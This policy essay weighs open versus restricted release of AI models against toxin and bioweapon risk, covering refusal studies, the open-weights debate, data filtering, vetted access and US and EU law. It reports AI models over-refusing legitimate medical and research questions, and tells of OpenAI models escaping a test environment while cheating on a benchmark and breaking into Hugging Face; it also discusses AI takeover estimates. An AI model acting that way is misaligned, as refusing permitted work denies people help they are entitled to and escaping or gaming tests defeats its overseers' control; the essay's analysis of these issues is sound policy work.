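Fable 5 got 96.6% of the licensing exam questions right when it answered, so it wasn't refusing because the questions were hard. Over 92% of its refusals were in the exam's basic science part, which tests students before they begin clinical work. With rare diseases, it refused to suggest a diagnosis in 1,115 of 1,122 cases, including many of children with inherited metabolic disorders. When Okonkwo and colleagues tried a plainer version of the request, the model still refused about nine in ten. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused a third.

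These figures are probably out of date because Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards a month after the study and has since released a newer version. But toxicology stayed blocked, so toxicologists may have gained least from the change.

Working biologists have similar trouble with other models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 routine tasks from published research on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. One task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, much as researchers do when they develop antivenom. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had processed the request. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model declined 4%.

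Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that the right refusal rate for these tasks is zero, since some of the methods could be misused. But journals had already published the methods, so a model that refuses these tasks applies a stricter standard than scientific publishers do.

The two studies help explain why developers and users disagree about how much filters block, since a filter can seem narrow to a medical student but very broad to someone who works on venom. Anthropic (2025) described the protections on its Opus 4 model as "narrowly focused", which fits the finding that later Opus models refused almost none of the medical exam questions. Yet Opus models were also the strictest in the test of routine biology.

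Some over-refusal is unavoidable because poisoners are so rare. Suppose a provider receives a million questions about toxins, 100 of them from people who mean harm. If its filter blocks 90% of the harmful questions and 5% of the others, it stops 90 harmful questions and about 50,000 legitimate ones, or more than 500 for each harmful one. If a better filter blocked only 0.5% of legitimate questions, it would still stop more than 50 for each harmful one. That might be justified to prevent a murder, but most of the people who asked those 90 questions wouldn't have succeeded anyway.

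Better-targeted restrictions would help. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that the great majority of biological uses are legitimate and that only a narrow range of knowledge needs protection. With toxins, that knowledge is hard to separate from the rest because toxins are also an ordinary medical subject.

In most cases, secrecy probably doesn't keep the public ignorant for long. A student whom Fable 5 refuses can open a textbook or ask GPT-5. Supporters of release can't consistently argue that a poisoner can easily find the same facts elsewhere but a student can't. Legitimate users mostly lose time and convenience, but there are a great many of them, and a clinician treating a very sick child may not have time to spare. Nobody has measured how often a refusal has harmed a patient or stopped a research project.

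Vetted access should solve the problem for professionals who can get it. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that scientists outside the major research centres, in Brazil for instance, get blanket refusals. This is one person's complaint, but the problem is predictable in any system that requires credentials, because a provider can check a researcher at a famous university much more easily than one at a small, little-known college.

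### Safety tests that outsiders can't check

Refusals hinder outside checks as well as ordinary users. Okonkwo and colleagues tried to measure how well Fable 5 diagnoses rare diseases, but after 1,122 attempts they had six answers to score. Anthropic's documents said that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer blocked questions, but in 1,945 refusals the system never reported handing a question over. The researchers used the interface for software developers, so people using Anthropic's own app may have had a different experience. As outsiders, the team could not determine the reasons for the filter's behavior.

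The developers' own tests of dangerous abilities are even harder to check. Anthropic could hardly publish the virus protocols that biologists wrote in its trials, so readers have to trust the graders' error counts. Wintermute and colleagues, who criticize clumsy refusals, also restrict access to their full set of tasks and have published only two examples. Because of legal limits, even the secret results mostly concern proxy tasks.

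An outsider who can't see a test can't tell whether the task was too easy, the graders were too generous or the model refused unusually often. The Californian scientists' choice of antitoxin may have misled them, and a developer can mislead itself just as easily by testing a version of its model that keeps refusing.

Publishing the weights solves part of this problem. Anyone can now run public tests on Reflection AI's Beam to check the company's scores. But they can't check the company's trial of novices planning to recreate a virus without seeing the plans and the scoring, which would be dangerous to publish whether or not the weights are open.

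Much of the missing detail isn't dangerous, and withholding it protects a company's reputation more than the public. A company can say how many people took part, what training they had, what the comparison group could use, whether refusals were switched off, who graded the results and how far the graders disagreed. These details help critics judge the work without helping a poisoner. For example, an outside reviewer could object to the tiny expert panels behind Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 only because Anthropic had disclosed their size.

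### Who can see what the public can't

Supporters of restriction can accept most of this and still want the weights kept private. A developer can warn the public about a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did when it said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. Voters can act on that statement without downloading the model, but they have to decide whether to believe a company that benefits from sounding responsible and from advertising a powerful product.

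Independent evaluators are the usual way to check a developer's safety claims without publishing the details. They can read the dangerous protocols, test the model with its refusals removed, and tell the public whether the developer's conclusions are sound. The Microsoft researchers who tested DNA screening made a similar arrangement when they let a nonprofit decide who could see their most sensitive data.

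In the botulinum case, the CDC was a highly qualified evaluator, yet it waited more than two years because one scientist could say no. An evaluator that depends on an AI developer's goodwill is in the same position. It needs the right to see the model and the test records, and to publish its conclusions even if the developer dislikes them. Keim's idea of a neutral third party provides for access but not for the right to publish.

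Even a good evaluator can share the developer's blind spots, particularly in a field this small. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that people with access to secrets gain status from it and then tend to see publication as a threat. Bostrom adds that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and that exceptions can wear them away, which is a reason to be wary of each new exception to openness.

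Supporters of restriction make their strongest argument when they say that nobody can take back a disclosed fact. The toxin sequence that the California researchers withheld in 2013 became public 14 months later, and the wait for the sequence itself did little harm. If they had published it at once and the antitoxin had really failed, nobody could have withdrawn the sequence. The argument is stronger for a model, which contains many such facts and can explain them.

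The fact that a release can't be undone doesn't justify keeping evaluators waiting, because lost time can't be recovered either. If someone had used the toxin in 2012, American doctors would have been treating patients without knowing whether the antitoxin in their stockpile worked. It also doesn't justify hiding how a safety test was run. A company can publish withheld weights later, but legislators writing rules this year need the test results now.

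## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Many people besides evaluators work to prevent or limit harm, including doctors, food inspectors, chemical weapons inspectors and computer security teams. Supporters of open release often argue that these defenders gain more from a capable model than attackers do.

1. Defenders work noticeably better with a capable model.
2. They need a model they can download, because a hosted one would refuse them, cost too much or expose their data.
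3. Their use of the model prevents more harm than attackers' use of it causes.

Most of the evidence comes from computer security, and only some of it applies to toxins.

### The July 2026 letter

Technology companies made this case to US policymakers in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter was prompted by the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It initially had 25 signatories, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic still hadn't signed.

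Much of the letter is about ordinary economic benefits. Start-ups and universities can build on a good model without training their own or paying top prices for simple tasks. Competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers lowers costs. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.

These benefits are real, but few require a model that is good at toxicology. A bank or a factory would lose almost nothing if an open model were bad at it, though a hospital might lose something.

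The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still argues against a ban, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If many people can examine a model, they can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as programmers do with open-source software. The letter's example of a threat is cyberattacks, and it doesn't mention biology or chemistry.

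The comparison with open-source software is weak when it comes to repairs. When someone finds a flaw in a program, users install the fix because the flaw puts them at risk. If researchers find that an open model gives good advice on poisoning, its developer can publish a safer version, but a poisoner will keep the old one. Openness would still be useful because it would let researchers warn the public.

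Axios observes that a company's business helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every new model that needs them, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, since they signed even though they mostly sell closed models, but signing didn't oblige them to publish anything.

### Amodei's reply

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models, as some officials were reportedly considering, would do nothing to prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

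Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customers' control. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, he argued, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute covid vaccines.

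The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested, since both oppose a ban and both accept that open weights carry some extra risk. Amodei claims only that wide access might not help defenders more than attackers, and the pandemic example is enough to show that.

His proposal to settle the question through rigorous testing before release is less convincing, because such tests mainly measure what a model can do. Whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on how many hospitals and laboratories use the model, how well they use it and how quickly they can act on its advice. A developer can't observe most of that before release.

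### The Hugging Face break-in

The best real example for the defenders' argument is from the same month. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and left a record of more than 17,000 actions. Staff tried to analyse the record with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the record was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the record outside the company.

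The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the attacking side had switched off its models' restrictions, while the victim's tools still had theirs. It concludes that restricting defenders' tools achieves almost nothing against a government, an insider or a company running this kind of test. That may be true of those attackers, but a provider's restrictions do apply to a would-be poisoner who uses an ordinary chatbot.

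The case supports the first two premises for computer security. But Hugging Face wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted the company to its vetted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Vetted access could have solved the original problem if Hugging Face had already had it when the attack began.

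A hospital with several unexplained poisonings could face the same difficulty. Its doctors might ask a hosted model about toxins, get a refusal and have no time to apply for special access. A downloaded model would be a useful backup, but it needn't be the most capable one available. Hugging Face needed a model that was good enough and wouldn't refuse, and GLM-5.2 was already public. The Hugging Face case therefore supports having some good open models more than it supports publishing every stronger one.

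### Why software is easier to repair

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether AI researchers can follow the practice in computer security of publishing flaws once the software's maker has had time to fix them. They argue that the effect of publishing depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, whether they can apply it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

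Programmers can often write a fix for software within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Medicine does much worse at both developing remedies and getting them to people.

| | Software flaw | Contagious disease | Toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main defences | A patch | Vaccines, drugs and keeping people apart | Early recognition, hospital care and sometimes an antitoxin |
| Time to develop a new one | Often days or weeks | Months at the very best for a vaccine, usually years | Usually years for a treatment |
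| How it reaches people | Automatic updates in many cases | Health workers have to give it to each person | Hospitals need supplies and staff who recognise the poisoning |
| Harm in the meantime | Attackers can hit more machines | Each patient can infect others | Only people exposed to the poison fall ill, but some may die before treatment |

Even in software, flaws aren't always repaired quickly everywhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that critical systems can go without patches for years or even decades, because nobody can shut them down or because the software's maker has gone out of business. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expects AI to speed up both the discovery of flaws and the writing of patches, and sees more room for AI to help defenders test updates before installing them.

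Finding a solution is only part of the work, and in medicine it may be a small part. A model might suggest a promising drug in an afternoon, but researchers still have to test it on people, manufacturers have to produce it, and doctors have to learn when to use it.

Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from locksmithing, which resembles medicine more closely than software does. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use. Burglars could use the information immediately, but the only complete fix was to replace the locks, one building at a time.

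Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that knowledge useful for an attack may be useless for defence. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Similarly, a doctor needs to know what a toxin does to the body, but seldom how to make it. A developer might therefore be able to publish a model that helps doctors more than poisoners, if it could remove the model's knowledge of how to make toxins without removing too much medical knowledge.

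Published research is probably most useful to people who can apply it but couldn't have discovered it themselves. For toxins, these are probably attackers with some scientific training but little knowledge of poisons, and defenders at small hospitals and poorly funded laboratories, since leading specialists already know most of what they could learn from a model. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

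### Why defences against toxins have to be ready in advance

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives three reasons to expect attackers to stay ahead of defenders in biology.

- Microbes can spread widely before anyone develops and distributes a treatment.
- Repairing a body takes more understanding than harming it. A medicine has to be safe, and a weapon doesn't.
- An attacker can choose one method from many, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.

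The first reason doesn't apply to toxins, but the other two do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. If that is right, giving defenders the best models first won't necessarily protect people against attackers who use older models. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it matters less for familiar toxins that doctors already know how to treat.

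Defenders also have less time to develop a treatment after a toxin attack than after a pandemic begins. Most victims of a pandemic fall ill long after the first cases, so a vaccine that arrives a year later can still save many of them, whereas a cure that arrives a year after a toxin attack saves none of its victims. Some toxins do serious damage within hours or days. Botulism antitoxin can stop the illness from getting worse but doesn't reverse existing paralysis, and some patients need a ventilator for weeks. Ricin has no approved antidote, so doctors can only support the patient while the body recovers.

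A model could help defenders most by helping doctors recognise a poisoning early. Suppose contaminated food poisons 50 people a day until inspectors remove it from sale. If doctors recognise the poisoning after two days, 100 people have been poisoned; if they take six days, 300 have. A model that helped a doctor connect two odd cases four days sooner could protect 200 people without any new treatment. If all the victims had eaten one meal together, recognising the poison sooner could improve their care but not reduce their number.

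Nobody can predict which hospital will see the first patient, which is a good argument for letting doctors everywhere ask a model about poisoning. A hosted model that doesn't refuse their questions could be enough for most of them. Open weights would matter more to clinics with unreliable internet or strict rules about patients' data.

### What AI offers defenders in chemistry

The OPCW advisory group's March 2026 report describes several defensive uses of AI, including identifying unknown chemicals. Laboratory instruments record a chemical's spectrum, a characteristic pattern, and software looks for a match in a library. These libraries cover only a fraction of known chemicals. AI models can predict the spectra of chemicals that nobody has measured, so inspectors may be able to identify a substance the library lacks.

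Other models combine readings from different kinds of detectors. This can reduce false alarms, because a harmless substance that sets off one detector is unlikely to set off another that works differently. The group also expects simulations to help emergency workers practise for chemical releases that would be too dangerous to stage.

Predicting toxicity could help responders decide what protection they need against an unfamiliar substance. In a study the group cites, models averaged 87% accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test, while repeated animal tests agreed with one another only 81% of the time on average. But the 2022 drug-discovery experiment used similar predictions to look for poisons, so this ability helps attackers as well as defenders.

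Progress on treatments for chemical weapons has been slow, and the group hopes that AI will speed it up. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and in some cases AI has cut the early stages to two or three years. Repurposing an existing drug is faster. During the covid pandemic, the company BenevolentAI took 48 hours to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment.

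Much of this would help less with toxins than with synthetic chemicals. The methods for identifying substances work mainly for small molecules, so they are more promising for saxitoxin than for proteins such as ricin.

Most of these uses also don't require publishing a powerful chatbot. The group found that off-the-shelf models are poorly suited to chemical spectra and that laboratories need models built for the purpose. It also warned that attackers could learn to deceive AI detectors, which is a reason to be careful about publishing even a purely defensive tool.

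The group did recommend one tool that open weights would make easy to set up, a chatbot for the OPCW on a secure system with no internet connection. It wants the chatbot kept offline partly because the OPCW handles confidential information from governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, already runs a chatbot on its own premises. A company could also install a closed model under contract. The OPCW's chatbot would mostly translate, summarise and look things up, so an older or weaker open model might be good enough.

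### Few tests measure defence

osint4cbrne complains that the existing chemical tests all concentrate on attackers. None asks whether a model can help an analyst spot a chemical weapons programme in public information such as trade records and satellite images.

osint4cbrne proposes a test based on documented past cases, mixed with similar but innocent ones. It would count false alarms as well as successes, and check whether the model was as accurate as it was confident. Because the test wouldn't need any dangerous information, anyone could publish it. The main obstacle is that there are few confirmed cases to build it from. osint4cbrne has only low to moderate confidence that the test would improve defenders' results, and high confidence only that chemistry gets too little testing.

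The complaint is fair, but the proposed test is designed to find weapons programmes, and a lone poisoner might leave no trace in trade records or satellite images. For toxins, researchers could give doctors written descriptions of patients, some poisoned and some with ordinary illnesses. One group of doctors would use an open model, another would use a hosted model with its usual safeguards, and a third would use no model. The researchers could measure how quickly each group suspected poison and how often it was wrong.

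That trial would directly test the first two premises of the defenders' argument and raise far fewer legal problems than a trial of attackers. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise shows that companies can run defensive studies, but it had no comparison group. Until somebody publishes a controlled trial, both supporters and critics are largely guessing how much wide access helps defenders against toxins.

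### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to weigh the deaths that open models might cause against their benefits. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compared publishing their weights with keeping them hosted behind good safeguards.

Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights would cause an average of about 100,000 extra deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of an enormous disaster. Greenblatt thought that open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as covid, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to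 be deadlier than covid.

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The ordinary economic benefits of open weights, compared with hosting the same models, were probably smaller. Counting only these costs and benefits, releasing the weights would do more harm than good.

Greenblatt still concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because open weights might reduce the much larger danger of AI systems escaping human control and taking over. Greenblatt put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights might lower it by letting outside researchers study and alter the models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

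Even a small benefit could offset the deaths that open release causes. Greenblatt expected AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release reduced that number by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused. But nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure that open release would lower the number rather than raise it.

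Greenblatt didn't recommend releasing such models, and described release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against it. Greenblatt expected to change this view once models could greatly speed up AI research, survive and copy themselves without human help, or make it much easier to develop new biological weapons.

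The argument is weakest on the benefits. One critic replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, offer the large ones only as hosted services, and still preserve most of the benefit to safety research. Defenders of the estimate could answer that some researchers did use fairly large models, and more would as the tools improved.

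Greenblatt also conceded that the benefits would be much lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Open weights might increase the danger of a takeover by helping more people advance AI in general. Because the benefit may not exist at all, it is a weak justification for an expected 100,000 deaths a year.

Other critics questioned the estimated number of deaths, arguing that terrorists rarely seem to choose the method that would kill the most people and that many simple methods go unused. Greenblatt agreed that this lowered the risk, but thought a few slightly competent attempts would justify the estimate.

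### The same calculation for toxins

Greenblatt's estimate depends on disasters that kill millions of people, and a toxin attack is very unlikely to do that. The table compares the pandemic estimate with an invented example in which an open model makes a toxin attack 100 times as likely as Greenblatt's pandemic. The attack in the example kills 1,000 people, far more than any known terrorist attack with a toxin.

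| | Pandemic | Toxin attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance each year | 0.33% | 33% |
| Deaths if it happens | 30 million | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths each year | About 100,000 | About 330 |
| Cost at $1–10 million per life | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $0.33–3.3 billion |

The general benefits described in the July 2026 letter could plausibly be worth more than $3.3 billion a year worldwide. If toxins are the only risk being weighed, someone could therefore defend open release without claiming that it prevents an AI takeover. But if hosted models or older open ones would provide most of those benefits anyway, only the remainder counts in favour of publishing the new model.

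Even if each attack can kill only a few people, the total number of deaths can be high. If an open model also helped people commit 1,000 additional murders a year by poisoning relatives or colleagues, those deaths would outnumber the 330 from large attacks. Fear of poisoning can also be expensive, especially if people stop trusting a common food.

A bigger problem for the argument is that a model's abilities in different fields tend to improve together. A model that reasons well about failed experiments may help one person make a toxin and another make a virus. If it does both, the pandemic risk accounts for nearly all the expected deaths, and the lower cap on deaths from toxins barely changes the result.

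A developer therefore needs evidence that its model gives little help with contagious diseases before it can justify a release by citing that lower limit for poisons, which don't spread. Removing virology from the training data might limit that help enough, and Greenblatt thought companies should do at least that much before publishing such powerful models.

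## Choices between full release and full restriction

A developer has several options between publishing a whole model and keeping it on a company's servers. It can remove virology from the training data, approve users individually, or use test results to decide how widely to share the model. Legislators can make some of these decisions for the developer.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best evidence for filtering is still *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To filter the training data for some of them, they used a keyword search to find suspicious documents and a small AI model to select which of those to drop.

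The filtered models lost most of the dangerous knowledge, and they resisted attempts to restore it more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. That makes filtering the most promising safeguard for open weights.

The study's results may not hold for leading open models, which can be more than a hundred times larger, because larger models tend to learn more from each document the filter misses. The researchers also measured knowledge related to biological threats, not to chemistry or toxins. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Zhang notes that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of hands-on biology knowledge and troubleshooting. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter has worked without testing the finished model.

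An invented example shows how hard information about toxins would be to filter. Out of a million documents about toxins, 10,000 would help someone make one. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest leaves in 500 dangerous documents and removes 19,800 harmless ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% but wrongly flags 15% leaves in only 100 dangerous documents but removes 148,500 harmless ones, many of them about medicine or food safety. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse losing those documents would make a model at helping a doctor.

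Filtering may hurt doctors less than it seems to, because a filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it, and a hospital could supply its own reference books. An attacker who already has good sources could do the same, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for.

AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, and Anthropic have since worked on modular training, which aims to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. One training run could then produce a full model for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else, whereas filtering requires training two models.

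In a related experiment from December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic trained a small model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology this way. The method handled wrongly labelled documents better than filtering did, which would be useful for toxins. But separating biology from everything else is much easier than separating making a toxin from treating a poisoning. An experiment on a small model also can't show how cleanly the method would remove knowledge from a large one.

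Scientists could instead keep dangerous data off the internet. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to govern certain biological data much as hospitals govern health records. They worry about infectious disease data that could help AI design deadly viruses. A similar plan would do less to protect against familiar toxins, because the important facts have been in libraries for decades.

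### Vetted access and the people it leaves out

Vetted access leaves the knowledge in the model but limits who can use it. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations that work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2.

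Having people review applications for access is better than refusing everyone, because a reviewer can look at the applicant's employer, publications and funding, which a filter can't see. But these checks favour trained people, who may be the ones a model helps most if they mean harm.

There is little evidence on how many attacks vetting prevents. Providers don't seem to have published how many applicants they reject, or how often they later ban someone they approved. Those numbers wouldn't help a poisoner, so providers have no good safety reason to withhold them.

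Restricted access may exclude some legitimate users. Organisations apply rather than individuals, so a retired toxicologist or a student working alone may be unable to get access. The work of a poison control centre or a food safety laboratory might not count as biomedical research. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in some countries, whatever the applicant's reasons.

Laboratories in poorer countries have some of the strongest reasons to study toxins. The World Health Organization estimates that snakebites kill between 81,000 and 138,000 people a year, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers there who want to improve antivenoms need to ask AI models about venom, but a reviewer in California handling their requests for access may never have heard of their institutions.

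Suppose 1,000 large laboratories and 1,000 small ones apply for access, all honest. If the provider approves 95% of the large ones and 50% of the small ones, it turns away 50 large laboratories and 500 small ones. Even if a more careful check cost $1,000 per laboratory, checking every small one would cost $1 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model can easily afford that, so it could avoid much of this exclusion.

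The provider could also let a health ministry, a national academy or a nearby university vouch for applicants. Somebody might sell or abuse that privilege, but the provider could withdraw it. Developers of specialised biology software face the same problem. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) bases its proposals on interviews with experts.

Hospitals should apply for access before they need it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed for computer security. A provider could help by approving poison centres in advance and publishing how long an application takes.

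### Letting test results decide

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers make a model more or less open depending on how safe they can show it to be. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it under security rules, much as they now access medical records in the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

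The scheme lets developers grant openness in stages. It also gives companies a common standard, which they now lack. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable safety tests.

The weakest part of tiered access is the tier that lets researchers download weights, because one leak turns it into an open release. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and about 92% with 500. Sandboxes avoid most of this risk, but they limit what researchers can do and cost money to run.

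A tiered scheme also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Özcan and colleagues want developers to open advanced models only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. This requirement is sensible for a model well ahead of every open one, but too strict for a model that trails several others.

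### A model that knows chemistry but plans badly

The choice of test can change the release decision, as a hypothetical example shows. A model answers chemistry questions better than any open model, but it loses track of long projects and of what it has already tried. Its developer asks several groups to make a harmless compound in a laboratory. Everyone has the internet, and half of each group also has the model.

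| Group | Succeed without the new model | Succeed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 11% |
| Novices who also have a free model that plans well | 14% | 28% |
| Trained chemists | 40% | 60% |

Testing only the first group would mislead a developer into concluding that the model's poor planning makes it safe to publish. Trained chemists can do the planning themselves, and novices can get it from another model. Anyone who can download one open model can usually download two, so for an open release, the results for novices with a second model matter more than those for the first group.

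Zhang proposes that developers state in advance what kind of attacker a test represents, including the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In this example, the developer would have had to explain why the tests left out chemists and people who use several models.

On these results, the tiered scheme would keep the weights private for now. The developer could host the model for the public with safeguards on dangerous chemistry, and offer the full version to vetted chemists. It could also remove the most dangerous knowledge and test the reduced model again. If the results then rose from 14% to 15% in the second row and from 40% to 42% in the third, there would be a good case for publishing the reduced version.

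The decision should also have a review date, in case another open model becomes as capable. The developer shouldn't treat a model's weak planning ability as a lasting safeguard, because other people can improve the model after it is published.

A result for a synthetic compound would provide little evidence about toxins that plants or bacteria make, so the developer would need a second proxy task, such as producing a harmless protein. Even one trial with 50 people in each half-group would need 300 participants, about twice as many as the Boston trial. Small developers couldn't easily afford that. A government AI institute could run the trials for them, and Özcan and colleagues already want such institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods.

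### The law in December 2026

Developers can ignore a tiered scheme unless a law requires it. In early December 2026, no US federal law governed when a company could publish a model's weights. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had laws on the most powerful models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

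Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, does little about toxins (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It sets up a voluntary process that lets the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Officials decide which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities, so a model that was excellent at helping people make toxins but poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order also explicitly doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for publishing models.

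The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. But the administration has put more pressure on companies than the order suggests. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this made government approval the normal practice. This pressure works well on a company that hosts its model, but it can stop an open release only if officials know about the release beforehand.

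*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
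| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Sets binding standards, and tests models before even internal use |

The government's ability to act before release matters most for open weights, so the approval rule in MONITOR and the early testing in SAFE would do more about open models than a strong power to intervene later. A law also has to make clear that publishing weights counts as release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that treated open-source release as a form of deployment that had to comply with its requirements.

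A law's definition of a catastrophe could leave out most toxin attacks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, covered chemical and biological weapons, but an incident had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, to qualify (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A model that contributed to 1,000 separate murders by poison wouldn't meet that test, because the harm had to come from a single incident. Legislators may reasonably want to focus on the largest disasters, but they can't rely on such a law to deal with ordinary poisonings.

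SAFE has a similar gap. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A court might decide that this doesn't cover a poisoning by someone who followed a chatbot's advice, because the model didn't carry out the poisoning itself.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. If open models continue to trail hosted ones by about four months, people will have been able to download equivalents of today's best hosted models for more than a year by then. The three sponsors, one of them a Republican, have published only a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a minimum that states could strengthen.

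The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

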